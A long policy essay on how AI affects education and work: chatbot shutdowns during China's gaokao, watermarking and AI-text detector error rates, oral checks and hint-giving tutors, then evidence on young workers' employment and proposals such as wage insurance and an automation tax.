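The most ambitious restriction on cheating so far was in China during the *gaokao*, the university entrance exam that about 13.35 million people sat in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when someone uploaded a photo of a test paper, Alibaba's chatbot Qwen replied that the service was frozen during exam hours from 7 to 10 June. ByteDance's Doubao rejected the picture for breaking its rules. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reported that the companies planned to block photo-based question-solving again in 2026, but only during exam hours, and to leave everyday questions open.

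Some companies applied the block more selectively than others. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that in 2025 Doubao could still identify an ordinary landscape, while Moonshot's Kimi refused every image. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) notes that the restrictions also affected some university students.

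Such a shutdown is feasible because the exam has a fixed timetable. If the sessions last 20 hours in total, users lose the feature for about 0.2% of the year. Candidates across the country sit the exam at the same time, so a photo of a printed question during those hours is a strong sign of cheating. That makes the restriction much better targeted than a filter on essays. The few companies that run the most popular chatbots have to act together, because candidates would otherwise switch to whichever one stayed open.

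The shutdown also has much less cheating to prevent than it would if it were the only safeguard, because examiners already ban phones and the authorities use signal jammers and software that looks for abnormal behaviour. It matters only when someone gets a device past these measures or sends a photo to a helper outside, and a helper with a downloaded open-weight model could still answer. It is therefore unclear how much cheating the shutdown prevents. *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), a commentary from NTU, a university in Singapore, doubts that closing genuine loopholes was the main point.

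Other countries could copy this for a national exam with a single timetable. It would be harder where several exam boards test on different days, because the service would be unavailable for more hours in total.

### Why a permanent block on essays would fail

Students write essays over weeks, on thousands of topics, with different deadlines, so a block would have to operate all year. It would probably also be about as poorly targeted as the hypothetical writing filter, which did over three times as much harm as good.

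A block on essay writing would also be easy to get around. Writing a passable undergraduate essay takes a fixed level of capability, which downloadable models reached some time ago, so there is no adaptation buffer left to extend. If every large company refused to write essays tomorrow, students could use an open-weight model through a small website that same evening.

A university can still forbid its own students to use AI, which is a form of adaptation. In the admissions study, the programme banned AI but did not screen essays or punish violations. Applicants who used AI were still about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than similar applicants who didn't. Admissions staff seem to have marked down essays that sounded like AI. When Isley and colleagues tested the staff on a sample that was about half AI-written, roughly a third of the essays they suspected of being AI-written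 were human-written, according to the detector. An unenforced ban can therefore lead to an informal penalty that applicants can't see or appeal.

### Watermarking text

A watermark lets a developer identify its model's text without restricting what people can write. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into "green" and "red" halves at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green words. Text written without the model should contain about 50% green words. The probability that a 200-word passage of such text would contain at least 130 by chance is about 1 in 75,000.

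A watermark has a great advantage over ordinary detectors because the developer can calculate the rate of false alarms and set it as low as it likes. The main weakness is that Anthropic's watermark identifies only text from Anthropic's newest models, so a student can avoid it by choosing another company's model or an open-weight one. Thorough paraphrasing or translation can also remove the watermark. And if a student writes an essay honestly but asks the model to correct the grammar, the corrected text may carry the watermark too.

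Bloomberg reported in 2024 that OpenAI had held back a tool for detecting AI writing, partly out of concern that it might harm students who speak English as a second language. Watermarks would be more useful if all the large developers used them and shared one checking service, but they would still mostly catch careless students.

### How detectors work

Without a watermark, a detector has to judge from the writing itself. Many detectors rely on *perplexity*, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model:

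Perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word, given the words before it)

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, and 50 if it gives every word a probability of 1 in 50. AI text tends to score lower because models mostly generate likely words. Plain human writing with a small vocabulary also tends to score lower, which causes many false accusations.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts AI-text detectors into three families. The simplest use statistics such as the average probability or rank of a text's words. "Zero-shot" detectors make more elaborate comparisons, such as between the probabilities two language models assign to the same text. The third family consists of classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. According to Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero uses perplexity and "burstiness", the variation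 in perplexity across a text, while its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers.

AI detectors produce only a score, whatever method they use. A plagiarism checker can show the passage that a student copied, so the student and the teacher can compare it with the student's work. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors can't supply such evidence, so nobody can check an accusation against a source.

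### What a flag proves

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. A university runs 1,000 essays through it.

| | 20% of essays are AI-written | 2% of essays are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Human-written essays | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 16 | About 20 |
| Chance that a flagged essay is AI-written | 92% | 48% |

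The detector is the same in both columns, but in the second, slightly more than half of the accused students are innocent. The general rule is:

Chance that a flag is right = (AI share × catch rate) ÷ (AI share × catch rate + human share × false-alarm rate)

A flag is therefore least reliable in classes where few students cheat. A teacher who knows that a class rarely cheats should give a flag there less weight, even though the software reports the same score.

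Small error rates also accumulate. If a student writes 30 honest essays during a degree and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it is still 14%. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. In practice, errors may cluster on students with a particular style, who would be accused repeatedly while most of their classmates never were.

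*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an institution should first decide how many false alarms it can tolerate and then see which detectors still work. With a strict cap of 0.5%, only Pangram stayed under the limit without losing accuracy. At that rate, a university that checks 100,000 honest essays a year would still wrongly flag 500, so it needs a fair procedure as well as a good detector.

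### Error rates in 2026

The best commercial AI-text detectors have become very good at the easy cases. Epoch AI tested three of them in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each and on text from three leading AI models.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text missed, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
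| AI text missed, imitating a specific author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Even with zero errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The human passages came from well-known bloggers, short-story writers and scientists, whose writing may be easier to recognise as human than a first-year student's. Free tools are much less reliable. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of Jabarian and Imas's study, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. Even the commercial tools lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

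Editing with AI is a harder problem. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts and had an AI model either polish the abstract or write a new one from the article. The detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished abstracts, and another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38% to 49%, although people had written the originals. The prompt asked for a rewrite in better prose, which goes further than correcting grammar. When the researchers put the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, the two detectors flagged about 4% or fewer.

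If all the cheats in the 20% example used a humanizer this effective, the detector would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 16 honest students. Students who had planned to deceive would be the most likely to escape detection.

The evidence on how AI detectors treat non-native writers has changed since the first studies. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, recounts an experiment first published in 2023, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English-test essays from a Chinese forum as AI-written. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors made very few mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

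Later results are more reassuring about the best tools. Isley and colleagues found no higher rate of false alarms among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against people writing in Czech as a second language, partly because grammar mistakes make a text less predictable, and in Czech this outweighed the effect of a smaller vocabulary.

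But a university can still choose a bad detector. Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and the false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing of the English raised one detector's rate from 19.9% to 27.3% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Second-language writers also have more reason to polish their writing with AI, so a detector that is fair to them when they write unaided may still flag them more often in practice.

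Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of cheating, which seems right. A flag can justify looking at earlier drafts or talking to the student. Even that can harm students, because 42% of those in the UK survey named the risk of a cheating accusation as a reason to use AI less. One respondent who felt AI had made university worse described avoiding certain words for fear of setting off a detector.

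### Exams, oral checks and two lanes

A university can avoid most of these problems by watching students do the work. Staff time is the main constraint. The figures below are invented. They assume a course with 200 students, where an essay takes 30 minutes to mark and an exam script takes 20.

| Assessment | Calculation | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home essay | 200 × 30 minutes | 100 |
| Essay and a 15-minute oral check for everyone | 100 + 50 hours | 150 |
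| Essay and an oral check for a random fifth | 100 + 10 hours | 110 |
| Two-hour supervised exam with four invigilators | 8 + 67 hours | 75 |

The supervised exam is the cheapest option, which helps explain its appeal. But it can't test whether someone can research a question for a month and revise an argument. Some students also do much worse under time pressure than their ability would suggest. The table leaves out the separate rooms and extra time that disabled students may need.

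Exams aren't entirely secure either. Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) describes a case in New Zealand and quotes an expert who calls it "the tip of the iceberg" and doubts that a ban will solve the problem. Smart glasses can look like ordinary ones, so invigilators may have to inspect every pair, which would make exams more expensive and intrusive. Cheating in a supervised room is still much harder than cheating at home.

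Oral checks let a university keep the long essay. Random checks are surprisingly effective for the effort they take. If each course examines a random fifth of its students, a student who submits AI essays in eight courses has an 83% chance of facing at least one check. A student can prepare by studying the AI's essay, but then has at least learned something about the subject. But nervous students and those working in a second language may explain their own work badly.

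It matters whether everyone knows about the conversation in advance or it follows an accusation. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of procedures at all 140 British universities, finds that universities increasingly rely on declarations, oral examinations and admissions by students, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect. A student who has to prove innocence in an interview should know the evidence beforehand and be able to bring someone along.

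The University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach combines these methods. In the first lane, students complete secure, supervised assessments, where staff can control whether they use AI. In the second, assignments are open and students may use AI. The university doesn't need to detect AI use in the open lane, because this is allowed. Stephenson and Armstrong similarly recommend combining AI-free assessments with others in which students are expected to use AI.

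Splitting assessment into secure and open lanes saves staff time if the university secures only a few assessments. For example, if a degree has 30 assessed pieces of work, adding a 15-minute oral check to all of them takes 7.5 hours per student, while adding it to six takes 1.5 hours. However, students may neglect the open work and cram for the secure assessments. The university also has to prevent students from passing the degree on open work alone, or the final grade will still not show what a student can do unaided.

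### Tutors that withhold answers

None of this guarantees that anyone learns from their homework. The best-known evidence that a design can affect learning comes from Turkey, where Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment in high-school mathematics. Knowledge at Wharton gives the sample as nearly 1,000 students. In practice sessions, one group used a plain chat interface to GPT-4. A second used a version that incorporated teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only their usual materials, such as the textbook. Everyone later took a test without AI. KQED reports these results, each in comparison with the students who had no AI:

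| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

Students with the plain chatbot did better during practice but learned less. A teacher who saw only their practice work would have concluded that the software was helping. According to PsyPost, the vast majority of these students asked the chatbot for the answer, which was correct only 51% of the time, and copied it without understanding the material.

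The tutor only prevented the harm, though it is often described as a success. Its users did no better on the test than students who had practised alone, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. That result supports replacing a plain chatbot with a tutor much more strongly than it supports buying a tutor for a class that has no AI. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, which would remove one source of confusion but also give students more reason to copy answers.

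Newer trials are more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Students who had the chatbot did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the chatbot as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to begin with.

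This differs from the Turkish result, probably because the tasks were different. An undergraduate writing about a new subject can spend less time writing and more time reading, as Contractor and Reyes observed. A pupil doing practice problems has no other part of the task to spend the saved time on, because solving the problems is the exercise.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which a specially designed AI tutor outperformed active learning in class. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested a tutor called LearnLM on a mathematics platform in British schools. Human tutors checked every message and approved the vast majority without changes. The trial did not measure long-term learning, and a pupil at home has no human tutor checking the messages.

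### Whether students choose the tutor

An AI tutor that withholds answers protects only the students who keep using it. Several developers now offer a study mode that asks questions and gives hints, but a student can usually leave it with one click. No good public data seem to exist on how many students stay in a study mode when the plain chatbot is available, so developers would help schools by publishing their usage figures.

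Indirect evidence suggests that many students would leave a study mode. The review of guided tutors cites surveys of college science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. In the UK survey, 45% said saving time made them more likely to use AI, and a study mode takes longer by design.

As a rough illustration, suppose a school gave a whole class the tutor, 46% of the students switched to a plain chatbot, and the Turkish results applied. Average test scores would fall by about 8% (0.46 × 17%), even though the school had bought the better product. Students who find the work hardest would probably be more likely to switch, because they have the most reason to look for an answer.

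In a supervised classroom, a school can allow only the tutor. For work done at home, it has to change the incentives instead, for example by giving no marks for homework and setting a short test on the same material the next day. Copying an answer then earns no marks, and the tutor becomes the faster way to prepare. Redesign depends on adaptation here, because a good tutor may do little if the assessment still rewards copied answers.

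### Forbidding AI or assessing its use

Some teachers want to ban AI because they think that following a rule teaches honesty and that students need basic skills before they can judge a machine's work. The second reason has good support. In a case study in the UK report, medical students who diagnosed virtual patients with AI but no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident. The Star's *MIT report warns AI is causing 'cognitive surrender.' Universities are in a bind* (2026) shows that the worry extends well beyond school teachers and that university leaders disagree widely about what to do.

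The argument from honesty is weaker. Times Higher Education reports that most students deny using AI when it is forbidden, and if they are telling the truth, a rule has some effect without surveillance. But in the 2025 cycle of the admissions study, more than half of the applicants signed a statement that was apparently false. When a rule is so easy to break, cynical people may conclude that honesty is a disadvantage. Several students in the UK survey complained that classmates who used AI got better marks for less work.

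Others think schools should assess work done with AI, because students will work with AI later. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 68% of students considered AI skills essential, but only 48% felt their teachers were helping them develop those skills for their careers. In *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, Çelik (2026) objects to classifying AI use as either permitted or cheating, since second-language writers may be using it to learn.

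Assessing such work fairly is difficult. If everyone's essay is fluent, a teacher has to mark the choice of question, the evidence and the student's judgement about what to reject, but AI can help with these too. Access is also unequal. Students from better-off households were more likely to generate text with AI (59% against 51%), and only 38% of students said their university provided AI tools. A university that marks students on work with AI should give all of them the same tools.

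The two views conflict less once a school decides what each assessment is for. A ten-year-old learning to write a paragraph, or a nursing student learning to calculate a dose, should have to show the skill without AI, in a room where the school can enforce that. A final-year student writing a market report can use whatever a graduate would use at work, and then answer questions about the report. A teacher who wants to forbid AI in unsupervised work should ask whether the assignment would still be fair if a quarter of the class ignored the rule. If it wouldn't, the teacher should supervise the work, add an oral check or stop counting it towards the grade.

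## Applying the choice to jobs

Most capability restrictions make little sense as a way to protect jobs, because the harm comes from the same use that employers pay for. Governments therefore have to choose between influencing how employers use AI and helping the people harmed. That choice depends on who is losing work and how fast.

### Employment and pay up to mid-2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together the firms employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly take on, split the ranking into fifths, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI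 released ChatGPT.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | About +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Workers aged 35–40 | About +11% |
| Workers aged 22–25 | About −2% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the three least exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths | About −11% |

AI has not caused widespread job losses in these firms, but young people in exposed occupations have fallen well behind other young people. Their employment is 11% below its old level, while that of their less exposed peers is 10% above it. The ratio of the two (0.89 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.81) gives the paper's best-known figure, that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. Nearly half of that gap comes from employment growth in the less exposed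 occupations, and without that growth the shortfall would be 11%, so the 19% figure does not measure how many jobs AI destroyed.

The gap was 15% in July 2025, and experienced workers show nothing comparable. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and base pay has not adjusted in the same way. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also describes few layoffs but less hiring. Those companies are Anthropic's customers, so they may not be typical. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest that AI may also be slowing hiring across the whole American labour market.

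In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Outsiders can't easily check such statements. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to blame AI because that explanation sounds better to investors.

### Whether AI is the cause

Economists at Google attributed the decline among young workers to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), while other critics blamed over-hiring by technology companies, remote work or the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested several of these explanations and found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

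Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. They used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which Claude mostly does tasks in people's place from those in which it mostly works alongside them. Young people's employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this difference.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Those findings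 offer some confirmation, but few employers can have changed their hiring because of ChatGPT in 2022, the year it came out.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, by Fairlie and Wu (2026), is the most direct challenge. They used a national household survey to test whether recent graduates' unemployment rose unusually in the summer of 2026, and found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one adds nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment but doesn't change the result. They did find some sign of a link with remote work.

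Both studies could be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The graduate still loses income and the experience that leads to a better job. The evidence is strong enough to justify measures for people starting their careers, but it doesn't yet support a policy that assumes mass unemployment.

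### How much AI use automates

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude as automation, where the user hands over a task, or augmentation, where the user works through it with the model. For November 2025, Anthropic (2026) counted 52% of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation and 45% as automation. In the previous edition, automation led by 49% to 47%. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, puts the augmentation share for February 2026 at 53%.

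These changes are weak evidence about jobs. In the months before the November count, Anthropic added features such as file creation and persistent memory, which may account for some of the jump from 47% to 52%, and the rise since then is only one percentage point. PPC Land also reports a sharp fall in automation among companies that build Claude into their own software, but attributes it to a change in how workflows are classified. In June, Anthropic (2026) changed its sampling and added a new classifier, which makes comparisons over longer periods even harder. The index also counts conversations rather than hours of work. If AI helps ten people each do twice as much, every conversation may count as augmentation even if their employer decides that it needs only five of them.

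Changes in work at Anthropic may show where other companies are heading. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Over the same period, the share of junior positions in the company's technical hiring fell. Few other employers have reorganised their work around AI to this extent, so the figures are less useful as a measure of most workplaces today.

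### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Politicians have suddenly produced a great many proposals for dealing with all this. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts them into four kinds.

| Kind | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow automation to buy time | Human-review laws, bans on replacing certain professionals |
| Steers | Influence what employers and workers choose | Tax changes, public procurement, recruitment into nursing and the building trades |
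| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | Unemployment insurance, wage insurance, retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or who owns the gains | Public wealth funds, a guaranteed income, a shorter working week |

*Brakes* restrict how employers use AI without changing the model, so they count as adaptation. In 2025 Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. A 2024 California law requires human judgement in certain sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for a treatment. Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have passed similar laws.

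A rule requiring people to review AI decisions may protect far fewer jobs than its supporters expect. Suppose an insurer employs 100 people who each decide 20 claims a day. If AI drafts every decision and one person can approve 100 drafts a day, the insurer can obey the rule with 20 people. A staffing rule that fixed the number of claims per employee would save the other 80 jobs, but customers would pay for them through higher premiums. Restrictions are easiest to justify when the person's judgement is worth paying for in itself, as it may be when an insurer refuses a cancer treatment.

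*Steers* are meant to make a different choice more attractive. Bills in New York would tax companies that replace human workers, or deny those companies subsidies. A less confrontational approach is to stop the tax system from favouring machines. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 in wages and $7,500 in payroll tax, while software that does the same job costs $54,000 and escapes the tax. The employer saves $3,500 by automating, although the worker is cheaper before tax. Equal tax treatment would keep the worker in the job and avoid a wasteful purchase. If the software cost $5,000, the employer would automate either way, so tax reform can correct a bias towards automation but can't stop automation that is much cheaper than a worker.

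Tax reform is one of nine policy directions that Acemoglu and colleagues propose to encourage pro-worker AI. Others involve public procurement and investment in areas such as health care and education, where governments pay for much of the work and can demand tools that support staff. For example, a public hospital could write a plan for the time nurses save into the contract. Private employers face less scrutiny, especially since under 6% of US private-sector workers belong to a union and the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be the least unionised.

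*Buffers* are the most familiar measures. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's pay until the person finds a job. *Wage insurance* then covers part of the difference if the new job pays less than the old one. If someone who earned $60,000 takes a job at $40,000, insurance that covers half the difference pays $10,000 a year. This gives people a reason to accept work quickly and protects them against the lasting loss of income that often follows a layoff. Anthropic has proposed a form of wage insurance.

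But both kinds of insurance only help people who have had a job. A 23-year-old who has never been hired gets nothing from either, although the evidence of harm is strongest for young people. Retraining could reach them, and New Jersey legislators have introduced bills to create a right to it. Brookings is sceptical about relying on it, because the United States spends little on training compared with other rich countries and gets poor results. Funded apprenticeships look more promising for new entrants because they come with a job, and both parties support them.

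*Shifts* go further. A public wealth fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, so that people would gain from automation even if it reduced their pay. The sums would have to be very large to matter, since $100 billion a year split equally among 340 million Americans is about $294 each. The same money would provide $20,000 each for five million people who had lost their livelihoods. Democracy Journal therefore argues for spending AI revenue on new jobs in useful work and on a basic floor for people who work, rather than on equal payments to everyone. Equal payments are simpler to run, though, and don't require an official to decide whether AI caused someone's loss.

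Politicians so far show little interest in compensating people who lose out from AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2% were for promoting and investing in AI, 21.8% for regulating or restricting it, 20.6% for training and 2.3% for compensation. Speeches may not match the laws that parliaments pass, and demand for compensation may grow once more people lose work. But a government that allows automation now and promises to share the gains later is relying on a policy that few politicians currently mention.

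### The AI Layoff Trap

Compensation deals with the harm to workers. Slowing automation may also benefit the companies themselves, because workers are customers too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of identical firms that sell to the public, including their own and each other's workers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the entire saving, but the worker then spends less, and all the firms share the lost sales. With ten firms, the firm that replaced the worker bears only a tenth of that loss.

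The model uses these quantities:

- *w* is the wage for a task, *c* is the cost of having AI do it, and *s* = *w* − *c* is the saving.
- *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.
- *η* is the share of the lost wage that a new job or benefits replace.
- *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* is the demand the industry loses for each automated task.
- *N* is the number of firms.
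- *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm moves from its easiest tasks to its more difficult ones.

Each firm automates until the saving on the next task no longer covers the difficulty of automating it plus the firm's own share of the lost demand, *ℓ*/*N*. If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole of *ℓ*. Unless either choice is zero or total automation, this gives:

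Share of tasks each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*

Share that would be best for all the firms = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

Over-automation wedge = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) ÷ *k*

Suppose *w* = 1, *c* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.4, *η* = 0.5 and *k* = 1. The saving is then 0.5 and the lost demand is 0.2 per task.

| Number of firms | Lost demand each firm bears | Share it automates | Best share for all firms | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
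| 1 | 0.20 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 40% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 48% | 30% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 49.8% | 30% | 0.198 |

A monopolist makes the right decision because it bears the whole loss of demand. Competition makes the problem worse here, although it usually benefits the public.

To see why foresight doesn't help, suppose each of ten firms has 1,000 jobs that pay $50,000 a year. If they all automated 300 jobs, each would gain $2.25 million a year compared with no automation. If they all automated 480, each would gain only $1.44 million. But a firm that stopped at 300 while the others automated 480 would gain just $0.63 million, and one that automated 480 while the others stopped at 300 would gain $3.06 million. Each firm therefore earns more by automating 480 jobs, whatever the others do. Workers also lose when every firm does this, since their total income drops to 76% of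 its original level, compared with 85% if every firm stops at 300.

### Why a tax corrects the wedge and a basic income does not

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the harm it does to other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). In the example with ten firms, this is 0.18 of a wage, or $9,000 a year per job. The firm already bears $1,000 of lost demand, so with the tax it bears the full $10,000 and stops automating at 300 jobs.

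A basic income doesn't change how many jobs a firm chooses to automate. Because everyone receives it, with or without a job, it adds the same amount to the firm's revenue whether the firm automates 300 jobs or 480. If 480 was the more profitable choice before, it still is. A tax on profits doesn't change the choice either, because taking a fifth of the profit from every option doesn't change which one is most profitable.

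Some other measures would help a little. If wage insurance or better jobs raised the share of lost income that workers recover from 50% to 75%, lost demand would halve, and the wedge would halve to 0.09. Giving workers a quarter of all profits would reduce the wedge only from 0.180 to about 0.178, because workers spend only some of that money in the industry and most of the harm still falls on other firms. A voluntary pact among five of the ten firms would lower their excess to 0.10, but each would earn more by breaking the pact.

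The tax makes everybody better off in principle, but the government would have to decide who gets the benefit. At 300 jobs, each firm would pay $2.7 million a year, more than the $2.25 million it gained from automating, so owners would prefer the trap unless they got the money back. If the government returned all of it, owners would be better off than before the tax, but the people who had lost their jobs would get no help. Spending the revenue on retraining and wage insurance would help those people and reduce the tax over time, at the owners' expense.

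### What the result depends on

The wedge exists only if displaced workers recover less than their old income. If new jobs paid more than the old ones, demand would rise and firms would automate too little, which would call for a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely because workers displaced in earlier waves had large and lasting earnings losses. The model also assumes that owners spend less in the industry than workers do. When owners spend more of their profits there, the wedge narrows.

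The assumption that the lost demand stays within one industry is harder to accept, since call-centre workers, for example, spend very little of their pay on call-centre services. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, because layoffs in each would reduce sales in all the others. That is right if total spending falls. But a central bank can cut interest rates and a government can raise its own spending, and the model includes neither response. If these measures kept total spending up, workers would still suffer, but most of the argument about harm to firms would no longer hold.

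The result on basic income applies only to a fixed payment out of general revenue, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say it doesn't cover every design. A payment that rose automatically as automation spread would replace some of the lost demand and work more like wage insurance.

They describe the trap as a vulnerability, not something that has already happened. The sign of it would be falling profits in industries with mass layoffs. A government has reason to work out how it would collect such a tax, but little reason to impose one yet, because employment in the ADP firms has risen 6% since 2022.

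### Taxes that could leave all workers better off

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, nobody becomes permanently unemployed. Workers AI can replace move to other tasks for less pay, total output grows, and the government can tax the winners enough to compensate the losers.

They divide workers by their relationship to AI. Substitutable workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders, compete with it directly, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build it and are also useful elsewhere, so their pay rises faster than the economy grows. Teachers, doctors and others who neither build AI nor compete with it see their pay rise in line with the economy.

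While AI is gradually taking over the substitutable tasks, the model's equations give a simple rule for the gap between the first two groups:

Complementary pay ÷ substitutable pay = (AI productivity × a constant)^(1/*a*)

Here *a* is the weight of complementary labour in producing AI. If *a* is one half, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the pay ratio. The number of workers in each group doesn't appear in the rule, so retraining a coder as an AI engineer would help that coder but would not, on its own, narrow the gap for those left behind.

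The right tax depends on what the government wants to achieve. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and both start with pay of 100. As AI improves, substitutable pay falls to 80, then 60, then 50, while complementary pay rises to 130, then 200, then 500. To keep substitutable workers at 100, the government has to tax complementary workers at about 15%, then 20%, then 10%. The rate eventually falls because complementary pay grows faster than the shortfall. These figures are invented, but Jackson and Kanik also find that the tax rate rises and then falls. If the government instead wants all workers to share equally in the growth, it has to keep raising the rate.

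A monopoly selling AI would charge more for it than competing sellers would, which would slow displacement but also reduce the total gain available for sharing. Early on, its profits would be too small to compensate the losers, so the government would also have to tax workers whose labor complements AI. The finding that a monopolist avoids the layoff trap concerns a company that uses AI rather than one that sells it, so the two results are consistent.

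The two models lead to different conclusions about whether to tax automation itself. Jackson and Kanik would rather tax pay, because in their model a tax on production reduces output, while people work the same amount however heavily the government taxes them. That assumption is optimistic for highly paid engineers who can move abroad. Jackson and Kanik's model also predicts lower pay and steady employment for substitutable workers, whereas the ADP data show steady base pay and less hiring of young people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume fixed wages and job losses, which fits those data better, but nobody has yet observed the collapse in demand that their tax is meant to prevent.

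### When steering is better than compensating

If a government can compensate people cheaply, it should let companies choose the most productive technology and redistribute the proceeds. In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that steering innovation towards technologies that raise the demand for labour becomes more valuable the less efficient the safety net is.

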